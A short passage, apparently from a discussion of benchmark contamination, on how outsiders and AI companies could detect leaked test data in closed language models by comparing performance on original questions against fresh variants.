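Outsiders can still compare a closed model's scores and token counts on original questions and fresh variants, which would expose a drop as large as Model B's. The companies also have the full traces and the probabilities, and they could train twins at least for the later stages of training, where a leak costs much less to reproduce than in pretraining.
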